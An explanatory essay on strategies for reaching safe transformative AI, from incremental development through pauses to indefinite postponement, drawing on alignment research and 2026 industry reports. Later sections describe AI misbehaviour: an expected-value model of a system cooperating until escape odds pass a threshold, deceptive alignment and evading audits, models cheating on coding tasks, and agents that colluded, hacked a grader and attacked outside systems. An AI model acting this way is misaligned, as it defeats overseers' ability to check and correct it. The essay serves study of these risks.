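# Strategies for reaching safe transformative AI, from incremental development to indefinite postponement

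## The four strategies and the scale that connects them

Many researchers expect artificial intelligence to become powerful enough to remake the economy and the balance of power between states, but they disagree about how to get there safely. Some would keep building more capable systems, making each one safe before starting on the next. Others would slow the field down, or stop it until they have finished some other work. A few would never build such systems. They disagree about the order and pace of the work, so two people with the same estimate of the danger can favor different strategies.

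### Transformative AI, alignment and metastrategy

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy explained its use of the term in 2016 and later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution". The definition refers to the original industrial revolution, which moved whole populations off the land and multiplied what a worker could produce. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, adds that the term defines AI by its effects. *Superintelligence* is instead defined by ability, as AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. A system could fall well short of superintelligence and still be transformative, for instance by doing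 most office work cheaply.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, including when it could do otherwise. A system that behaves well only while people can switch it off may be useful, but it is not aligned in this sense.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, distinguishes two kinds of plan for achieving alignment. A *strategy* is a high-level approach to the technical problem, such as having AI systems learn human values or handing alignment research over to AI. A *metastrategy* is a high-level plan for arriving at a solution in time, including what people should work on first and what has to wait. The two choices are partly independent. Value learning suits a researcher who wants to stop and prove theorems first, as Kosoy does, but a company that trains a new model every few months could pursue it too. Delegating the research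 to AI leaves less freedom, because somebody must first build AI that can do it. Kosoy admits that "high-level" is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, since many layers of detail lie between a general direction and a design an engineer could implement.

### Kosoy's four types

Kosoy set out four metastrategies in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, a post of December 2023.

Of the four strategies, incrementalism is the closest to what AI companies say they follow. Developers find an advance in capability by any means that works, align the resulting system, check it, and repeat. Kosoy described this as more or less the plan that relatively safety-conscious people at leading companies present, but she denied that the companies follow it.

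She prefers the theory-first strategy, which she calls "conservative". Under this strategy, other work on AI capabilities stops as far as possible while researchers develop a mathematical theory of agents that is strong enough to support alignment methods they can be confident in. They then test those methods with great caution. She thinks the main way the strategy can fail is that someone not covered by the halt builds unaligned transformative AI first.

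The human-enhancement strategy, which Kosoy calls "transhumanist", is to halt AI development, raise human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. She names Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, as its advocate. She is pessimistic about it but would consider pursuing it alongside the theory-first strategy, because enhancing people does not advance AI capabilities.

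Indefinite postponement means preventing transformative AI with no planned date or condition for resuming development. Kosoy calls it "Butlerian", a name that recalls the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. She found few advocates for it but kept the category because most other plans fall somewhere on the scale leading to it.

She argued that a competent civilization would choose the theory-first strategy, since no other path seems to lead to a good long-term outcome without unnecessary risk. She conceded that this does not show what is best in our actual civilization. One commenter replied that even a competent civilization would choose it only if it held long-termist and roughly utilitarian values, which humans tend not to. That reply is weaker if the catastrophe could come within the lifetimes of people now alive, because they would then have selfish reasons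 for caution, although they would also have selfish reasons to hurry if AI might cure what would otherwise kill them.

### Extent and duration

Kosoy placed most metastrategies on a continuum with indefinite postponement at the extreme. A plan's position depends on how far its supporters would go in stopping irresponsible AI research, and for how long. The extent is how much work stops and at how many organizations. The duration may depend on a date or on a condition. A plan can rank high on one and low on the other, in which case no single ordering is correct. For example, it isn't obvious whether a one-year shutdown of all AI research should rank above or below a permanent ban on one dangerous technique.

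| Plan or measure | Extent: what stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Incrementalism | Little; ideally, other developers' use of each new capability | Until developers have aligned the current system |
| Six-week training delay | One training run at one company | Six weeks or somewhat more |
| Ten-year treaty | Runaway AI self-improvement, in the signatory countries | About a decade |
| Theory-first strategy | Capability work outside the theory program, as far as possible | Until theory and tests support confident methods |
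| Human-enhancement strategy | All AI work, or all that could advance capabilities | Until enhanced people can take over |
| Permanent ban (indefinite postponement) | All work that would lead to transformative AI | No end |

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced a six-week delay in training the company's next model, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. One commenter under the post wondered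 whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

Even if the delay is entirely sincere, it is small, which limits what it can achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated its effect using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. With pretraining postponed for six weeks while the rest of Anthropic's research continued, the median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the same modeling, if Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model in its own AI research throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.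 This shorter wait has a larger effect because it slows the research that drives progress and is repeated with each new model.

The best-developed example of the ten-year treaty is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the same group. As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to prevent runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster than anyone can follow, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. The treaty lasts a long time and covers the major powers, but it stops only part of what AI developers do and lets a great deal of AI work continue. By the mid-2030s of the scenario, only 8% of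 Americans are in paid work.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* tries to quantify how much depends on choosing that part well. It estimates the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with ten years of harsh, uniform limits on computing power and no exception for safety research, and 95% with a well-executed Plan A, also lasting ten years. These are the personal judgments of someone who helped write the plan, and the 95% in particular deserves suspicion. The reasoning behind the figures is stronger than the figures themselves. Uniform limits would hold back safety research too, including the help that more capable AI systems could give to it. They might also freeze the field at a stage whose lessons do not carry over. Years of safety work done before the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, would have been largely useless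 afterwards. A coordinated slowdown also lets developers accept a less efficient design because it is safer, such as one whose reasoning people can read. For these reasons the essay rates a good five-year slowdown above a poor ten-year one. More extent therefore does not always mean more safety, and the number of years means little unless we know what people may do during them.

A permanent ban has the maximum duration, but its extent can still vary. A ban on superintelligence alone could leave today's models in use, and perhaps let them improve up to some threshold. A ban on transformative AI has to cover less capable systems too, since systems below the level of superintelligence might transform the world. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, says that even a very broad shutdown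 might permit applications that are harmless beyond reasonable doubt. He objects that such shutdowns concentrate on forbidding things, and can thereby avoid the harder problem of designing a way for alignment research to continue while capability research waits. This objection applies to a halt meant to give alignment research more time, but less to a true permanent ban, which doesn't have that purpose.

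Carlsmith also distinguishes restraint by a single developer from restraint by many, which shows how the duration and extent of a slowdown constrain each other. A leading developer can slow down alone and use its lead to work on safety, but only until the others catch up. According to the Amodei passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that slows down alone for longer than that loses the frontier to another developer. It may still have reasons to do so, and it can publish safety research from behind, but others will continue the dangerous work. A slowdown of years therefore has to include rival companies and ultimately rival countries, which is why the middle of the table contains little that a company could do on its own.

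### The AI defense system

Aligning one system doesn't stop others from building an unaligned one. Each of the four metastrategies therefore needs what Kosoy calls an *AI defense system*, which prevents people from building unaligned transformative AI or disables it once it exists. Under the theory-first strategy, the cautious tests lead up to deploying one. Incrementalists deploy the best defense that current capabilities allow, if any, and then move on to the next advance. Enhanced humans would have to devise one as well as solve the rest of the problem.

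The term is deliberately vague about what the defense looks like. Yudkowsky had spoken of a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that ends the danger. The notorious example was melting all GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Kosoy thought this phrase carried too many assumptions and tended to derail the discussion into politics. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, objected to the act itself. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he agreed that humanity needs a large change of course, but argued that no single person, institution or AI system should bring it about. He argued that an institution does damage just by being willing to take such a step, and that this damage might outweigh the benefit or prevent the step altogether. In his view, a defense could be the work of many people, with no single actor in charge.

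It could also consist largely of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. It is unclear whether defenders with aligned AI could hold off an unaligned system capable of taking over. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post that examines this question, finds no consensus and recommends preparing for both answers. Participants disagree partly because they imagine different threats. Some have in mind a sudden seizure of power, others a slow loss of human influence. If attack beats defense, a developer cannot rely on disabling a hostile system after it is built, so every metastrategy has to put more weight on preventing its construction, which pushes each toward greater extent and longer duration.

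Supporters of indefinite postponement cannot use transformative AI to defend against transformative AI, because building it would bring about what they mean to prevent. They also could not count on disabling an unaligned system that somebody had secretly finished, since they would have nothing of comparable power to use against it. Their defense therefore has to be preventative, as Kosoy noted, and has to rely on human institutions and weaker technology.

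The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted an international agreement that suggests what such a defense would contain. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article I forbids the signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone within their jurisdiction work toward it. States that try to build it anyway would first face sanctions and restrictions on assets. If those fail, Article XII recognizes a right to narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities involved. None of these measures depends on transformative AI. The agreement's title refers to "premature" creation, so it is not itself a permanent ban. A permanent ban would need the same kind of enforcement indefinitely, and Kosoy suspects that building an adequate defense this way is harder than solving alignment.

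### What the scheme leaves out

Some early readers of Kosoy's post found the names for these plans useful. One commenter doubted that the classification helped at all, and listed well-known research programs that did not fit it without losing important detail. These included Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that works as a pure scientist, Davidad's Open Agency Architecture, and OpenAI's plan to build an AI alignment scientist. The commenter added that the scheme leaves out governance, politics and how organizations are run, and that Kosoy had criticized her own favorite less thoroughly than the others.

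The list of programs is the weaker part of this objection. Several of them are strategies in Kosoy's sense, which she never meant to sort. OpenAI's plan is clearly one of these, since delegating alignment research to AI is one of her own examples of a strategy. It requires capable AI first, so it fits most naturally with incrementalism. Bengio's proposal is a better counterexample because it combines a specific AI design with proposals for governance, and it could go with either a halt or a fast development program.

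The complaint about governance is harder to answer. Two ten-year slowdowns of the same extent would occupy the same point on Kosoy's scale even if one central authority controlled the first and many national regulators controlled the second. Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint but worries most that international restraint tends to concentrate power, which the scale doesn't measure. The scale also leaves out the choice of method. Another commenter pointed out that the theory-first strategy combines two separate decisions, to take longer and to rely on mathematics, and that one could take just as long while relying on experiments or psychology.

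A single line is still good enough for some comparisons. It shows roughly how much cooperation a plan needs from people who do not share its aims, since that rises with both extent and duration. One company could start an incrementalist plan tomorrow, but indefinite postponement requires everyone to comply, including people not yet born. The line also helps locate disagreements between people who sound alike. Amodei and Lifland both want AI development to go more slowly. Amodei calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, and holds that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland believes that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international deal. If the deal failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development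 as slowly as the competition permitted. So the same person can recommend quite different points on the scale, depending on what other countries do.

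## Incrementalism: advancing capabilities and alignment in turn

A single company can start on incrementalism without others, but each round of alignment work has to finish before the next advance in capabilities arrives. These advances have been arriving faster in 2026.

### The loop and what it needs

Kosoy wrote the strategy out as a loop:

1. Find an advance in AI capabilities by any means that works, including trial and error.
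2. Find a way to align the new design, preferring methods that should still work on more capable systems.
3. Check the result with experiments and with interpretability tools, which let researchers examine what happens inside a model.
4. If the check fails, return to step 2.
5. If possible, deploy an AI defense system that uses the capabilities now available.
6. Return to step 1.

Under step 4, a design that fails its check goes back for more alignment work, and the developer may not start on the next advance until it passes. Kosoy argued in 2023 that companies do not really follow the loop, because they do not meet this requirement. At the time, developers had no general remedy for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) or hallucinations (made-up claims stated confidently). They patched what they could and moved on to more capable models. Kosoy did not think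 these two faults were important in themselves, but she took them as evidence that an unsolved alignment problem does not hold up the next advance.

Step 5 has at least a partial example. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. Defenders now have more trouble patching flaws than finding them. Patching these vulnerabilities would close some of the easiest routes for a hostile AI, but it would not stop anyone from building such an AI.

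Even a developer who follows step 4 needs favorable conditions. Above all, aligning and checking a system must take less time than the next advance. A developer can ensure this for its own models by waiting, but it cannot make its rivals wait, and they may build on its discoveries. Alignment methods must also carry over from one system to the next, at least in large part, or developers must start over each round. The checks must catch real failures, which is hard if a model behaves well only while it expects a test. Finally, the failures must be survivable, because the loop corrects mistakes only after they appear and cannot fix a system that passes every check and then takes control.

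### "What would you do with the extra time?"

The main argument for building first is that researchers learn most about alignment from capable systems, which somebody has to build before anyone can study them. Calls for a pause began in 2023, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause made little sense then because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that one or two extra years of work on them, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

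A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates Amodei's point. As he describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed individual members for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small. A 2023 model could hardly have failed in this way, so nobody could have studied the failure then. But the incident also suggests that there may be little time to advance capabilities and alignment in turn. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

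His argument about 2023 assumes that the extra time would have gone into experiments on models. Kosoy would have spent it on mathematical theory, which does not need such experiments. Governments could have spent it preparing to verify a later slowdown, which would have been useful whatever models could do at the time. Anthropic now observes that verification regimes for other technologies took decades to build and adds, "We don't have that long," so three more years of preparation would have helped.

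The argument also lacks a clear stopping point. Researchers will nearly always learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so a developer could use the same reasoning at any date to keep going. Amodei thinks the right time to slow down is now, because the models have become informative and are not yet catastrophically dangerous. His judgment depends on an accurate forecast of when the danger will arrive.

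### The race to the top

The models most worth studying are at the frontier, so incrementalists have a reason to want careful developers there. Amodei gives a second reason, the "race to the top", in which a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, shares its risk analyses with the public, and makes good practices a competitive advantage. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

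Amodei's best example is recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures, and he runs the company whose existence the argument is meant to justify, but the mechanism is plausible.

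Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues from this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces other companies to run both races. He considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still pull others upward, though less strongly. He likes the effect on recruiting but suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

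A leader helps the loop if it shortens everyone's alignment work by more than it shortens the wait for the next advance. Neither writer measures either effect. The recruiting story is decent evidence that safety practices spread between companies, but capabilities spread too, and Amodei does not claim that safety practices spread faster.

### Unpredictable progress

Kosoy's objection is that progress may come in jumps, and she sees two ways for a jump to break the loop.

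A discovery may change how AI systems work so much that the old alignment methods no longer apply, even with modifications. Suppose that a company aligns its chatbots by having people rate their answers, and then finds a design that works on its own for weeks and takes more steps than anyone has time to read. The company is stuck between steps 2 and 4 until it invents a new method, and a long delay is dangerous if the discovery leaks. Much of its earlier alignment work may also have been wasted.

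A discovery may also make systems suddenly much more capable. This immediately opens a gap between the best AI and the best *aligned* AI, however quickly alignment work proceeds afterwards. If the gap is large enough to give the new system a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to overcome all opposition, the result is a catastrophe. If the gap is smaller, careless developers may still learn of the discovery and widen it with advances of their own.

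In 2023 Kosoy noted that few large and unexpected innovations had occurred while AI companies had claimed to follow incrementalism, so nobody had really tested the strategy against one. According to Anthropic, ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer architecture, arrive years apart, and most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Incrementalism suits that kind of progress well. But that was the interval when humans did the research. If AI makes research several times faster, such ideas could come months apart, and developers would have less time to adapt their alignment methods to each.

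### A nine-month alignment cycle

The loop can also fail without any jump, if steady progress is too fast. The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each of many tasks, then fits a curve for each model that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert ten hours, and it usually works much faster than the expert would.

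*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Suppose, for illustration, that aligning and checking a new model takes nine months. In that time, horizons double 2.5 times, growing by a factor of about 5.7. By the time the team finishes, the frontier has moved from 27 hours to about 153, or nearly four working weeks. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the cycle, and how much easier the task was under an earlier trend, when horizons doubled every seven months.

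| Time to align and check a model | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 9 months | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

A developer that follows the loop strictly does not train a more capable model during those nine months, so less careful rivals gain a 5.7-fold lead over it. A developer that trains new models while still aligning the last one opens the same gap between its own best model and its best aligned model. If the alignment team can always skip to the newest model, and each one takes nine months to align, the gap stays at 5.7-fold. If the team has to work through every doubling in turn because each brings new problems, the gap grows. After three years, developers would have gone through ten doublings and aligned four, so the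 best AI would be 64-fold ahead of the best aligned AI.

The 5.7-fold growth is more reliable than the figure of 153 hours because it depends only on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

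However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time length is multiplied by the same factor. This makes the older part of the trend look too impressive, but it matters less for models whose time horizons already exceed a day.

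A more serious doubt is whether the benchmark reflects real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend would predict. If real research is the better guide, a nine-month cycle has a smaller downside than the table implies.

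Time horizons measure how far the frontier moves while alignment researchers work, which is half of what the loop's main condition compares. The other half is how long alignment takes, and no comparable measure of that exists. The difficulty of alignment does not necessarily grow in proportion to the time horizon. A model with a 5.7-fold longer horizon may be no harder to align if the existing method still works, but it may be far harder if the model has become able to tell when people are testing it or has started doing work that its supervisors cannot follow.

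### AI that speeds up AI research

The pace could increase further through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, but it reported in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a standard test, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. Its average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

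Anthropic acknowledges that writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure and found that all of them implied at least a doubling of researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median guess was a fourfold increase in output, which the company thinks is somewhat too high.

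METR staff then spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic examining the question, conducting about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The published basis for this is an index of many benchmarks, on which recent progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

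Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve at more than twice the old rate to double the total, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, progress rises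 with the square root of labor, so a 2-fold speedup needs 4 times the labor and a 3-fold speedup needs 9. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra arrives at a very uncertain estimate of 10 times the labor, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. The speedup so far shows that extra labor can produce large gains despite a shortage of computing power for experiments, though the shortage could still slow progress later.

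Even well before a runaway process, though, the loop is hard to maintain, because developers have to plan their alignment work around a pace that experts have failed to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Companies may also be late to notice how far their own models have advanced. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So even if the jumps Kosoy expected never come, she may have been right that progress is hard to predict.

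### Delegating alignment research to AI

Incrementalists can answer that alignment research will speed up too, because AI will do much of it. If AI multiplies the labor of alignment researchers as much as that of capability researchers, alignment might keep up with capabilities at any pace.

The most encouraging evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Human researchers and Claude agents both worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score ran from 0%, the performance of the weak supervisor alone, to 100%, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work,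 for about $18,000. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

AI is worst at choosing research problems and deciding which results to trust, and alignment research requires a lot of both. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview suggested a next step for each, and another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred that suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier scored 51%. This sample favors the model because it includes only moments when the human chose badly. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the model's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

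METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is close to what step 3 of the loop requires. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success. This is easy in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much harder where nobody can quickly say what a good answer is.

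The slow parts of alignment research limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI does half the work of a nine-month alignment cycle ten times faster, and the other half remains human judgment and review, the cycle shrinks to about five months. Time horizons still grow 2.6-fold in that time. To shorten the cycle to 3.6 months, in which time horizons double once, AI would have to do two-thirds of the work at that speed. Anthropic has already met this limit in its engineering, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Capability research has slow parts too, but computers can more often score its results, so AI may well speed it up more.

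Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous", and does not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI's help. Anthropic thinks that in the near future AI will most likely do most of the development while humans still set the direction. It says it is unsure what would happen if AI took over the direction as well. The models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they cannot. Or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as each generation builds the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people may not be able to build and verify the tools needed to tell which is happening.

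## Checking whether each new model is aligned

If a misaligned model passes its check in the incrementalist loop, the developer moves on to the next advance and gives the model more access and autonomy than it should have, perhaps including a role in training and testing its successor.

### Good enough to sell

A developer has to decide what "aligned" means before it can check whether a model is aligned. Kosoy thought that AI companies in practice consider a model aligned if it behaves closely enough to its designers' intent to be a profitable product. This test can rule out some badly behaved models, since few customers will pay for a model that deletes their files. But it measures behavior under present conditions, when people can still correct the model or switch it off.

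A system might cooperate only while an attempt to escape human control is unlikely to succeed. Suppose it has a goal its designers did not intend. Judged by that goal, continued cooperation is worth *S*, a successful escape is worth *V*, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is *pV*, so the system does better by trying to escape only when *p* is greater than *S*/*V*. If escape is worth ten times as much as cooperation, the threshold is 10%. As capabilities grow, *p* might rise smoothly from 1% to 3% to 9%, and the system would behave perfectly in every round of checks, but at 11% it would stop cooperating. Kosoy imagined people gradually handing the whole economy to systems like this. She expected economic incentives to make the process very hard to stop, even if some problems showed up.

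In *deceptive alignment*, a system deliberately appears aligned because doing so serves some other goal. Kosoy pointed out that checks can also mislead without any deceit. Developers may pick a design that behaves well wherever they test it but whose internal reasoning is very different from what they expect, or the behavior may become too complicated for anyone to judge.

The natural remedy is to look inside the model. Kosoy argued that the loop cannot complete even one round without interpretability tools that can detect any unintended motive. But if such a tool finds no hidden goals, either the model is aligned or the tool has failed to detect its deception. To tell which, researchers need either a theory of what motives look like inside a network or another reliable way to learn a model's motives, which would make the tool largely unnecessary.

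### Many imperfect checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) accepts that nobody is likely to have an adequate theory in time. It proposes getting good at catching and correcting misalignment, much as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutters. The developer audits a model at several points during training, using many methods in parallel, including interpretability tools and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. When an audit turns up a warning sign, researchers look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. Developers put a model that passes into use but keep monitoring it, and can retrain it if they find problems. Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale when it found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and reduced the problem by adjusting the training.

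According to the essay, no single method is reliable enough, but about half a dozen together, each built to a high standard, should catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in systems roughly as capable as human experts. To get past all of them, a system would have to keep every hint of its intentions out of its written reasoning and internal states, and also tell real opportunities to do harm from artificial ones.

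Combining several checks works only if they are largely independent, meaning that when one misses a dangerous model, the others are no more likely to miss it. Suppose each of six checks misses 30% of dangerous models. If the checks are independent, the chance that all six miss a dangerous model is 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. Now suppose that one dangerous model in ten has a trait that defeats every check, while each check still misses 30% overall. All six then miss about 1 in 10 dangerous models, and adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps.

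A shared blind spot is worse when the developer keeps training until some model passes. Let *m* be the share of training attempts that produce a dangerously misaligned model, and *e* the chance that such a model passes every check. If aligned models always pass, the share of passing models that are dangerous is *me* / (*me* + 1 − *m*).

| Training attempts that produce a dangerous model | Passing models that are dangerous, with six independent checks | Passing models that are dangerous, with a shared blind spot |
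|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 47% |
| 99% | 7% | 91% |

So the same checks can be excellent or nearly worthless depending on how hard alignment is, which is what we were using the checks to help find out. Many failed rounds in a row suggest that alignment is hard, so Anthropic recommends changing plans if training keeps failing in the same way.

The table also makes the loop look safer than it is, because it holds *e* fixed. Each time developers retrain a model to remove a warning sign, they favor changes that make the sign disappear, whether or not the cause does too. The essay suggests that excellent versions of all its checks might withstand thousands of rounds of retraining, but that with only two or three checks, a misaligned model could pass after a handful of rounds.

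In practice, independent checks must draw on different evidence. Two AI reviewers that read the same transcript share any errors it contains, and if they are versions of the same model, they may also share errors of judgment. Researchers can look for common weaknesses by asking colleagues who know all the checks to build a misaligned model that passes them. If the colleagues succeed, the checks are inadequate, but if they fail, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because they have tried a small sample of the ways a model can be misaligned. This partly answers Kosoy, since a tool that finds planted faults has passed a real test, though it may still miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

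The essay limits its claim to systems not far above human level. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get past the checks in ways no human tester could have anticipated. The essay's hope is that aligned AI researchers of about human ability will be able to help by the time such systems exist.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei later gave as a reason to slow down, began while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment,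 and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They mostly studied July 7 to 13 and did not cover earlier incidents during training.

Some of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered other agents and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They apparently did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

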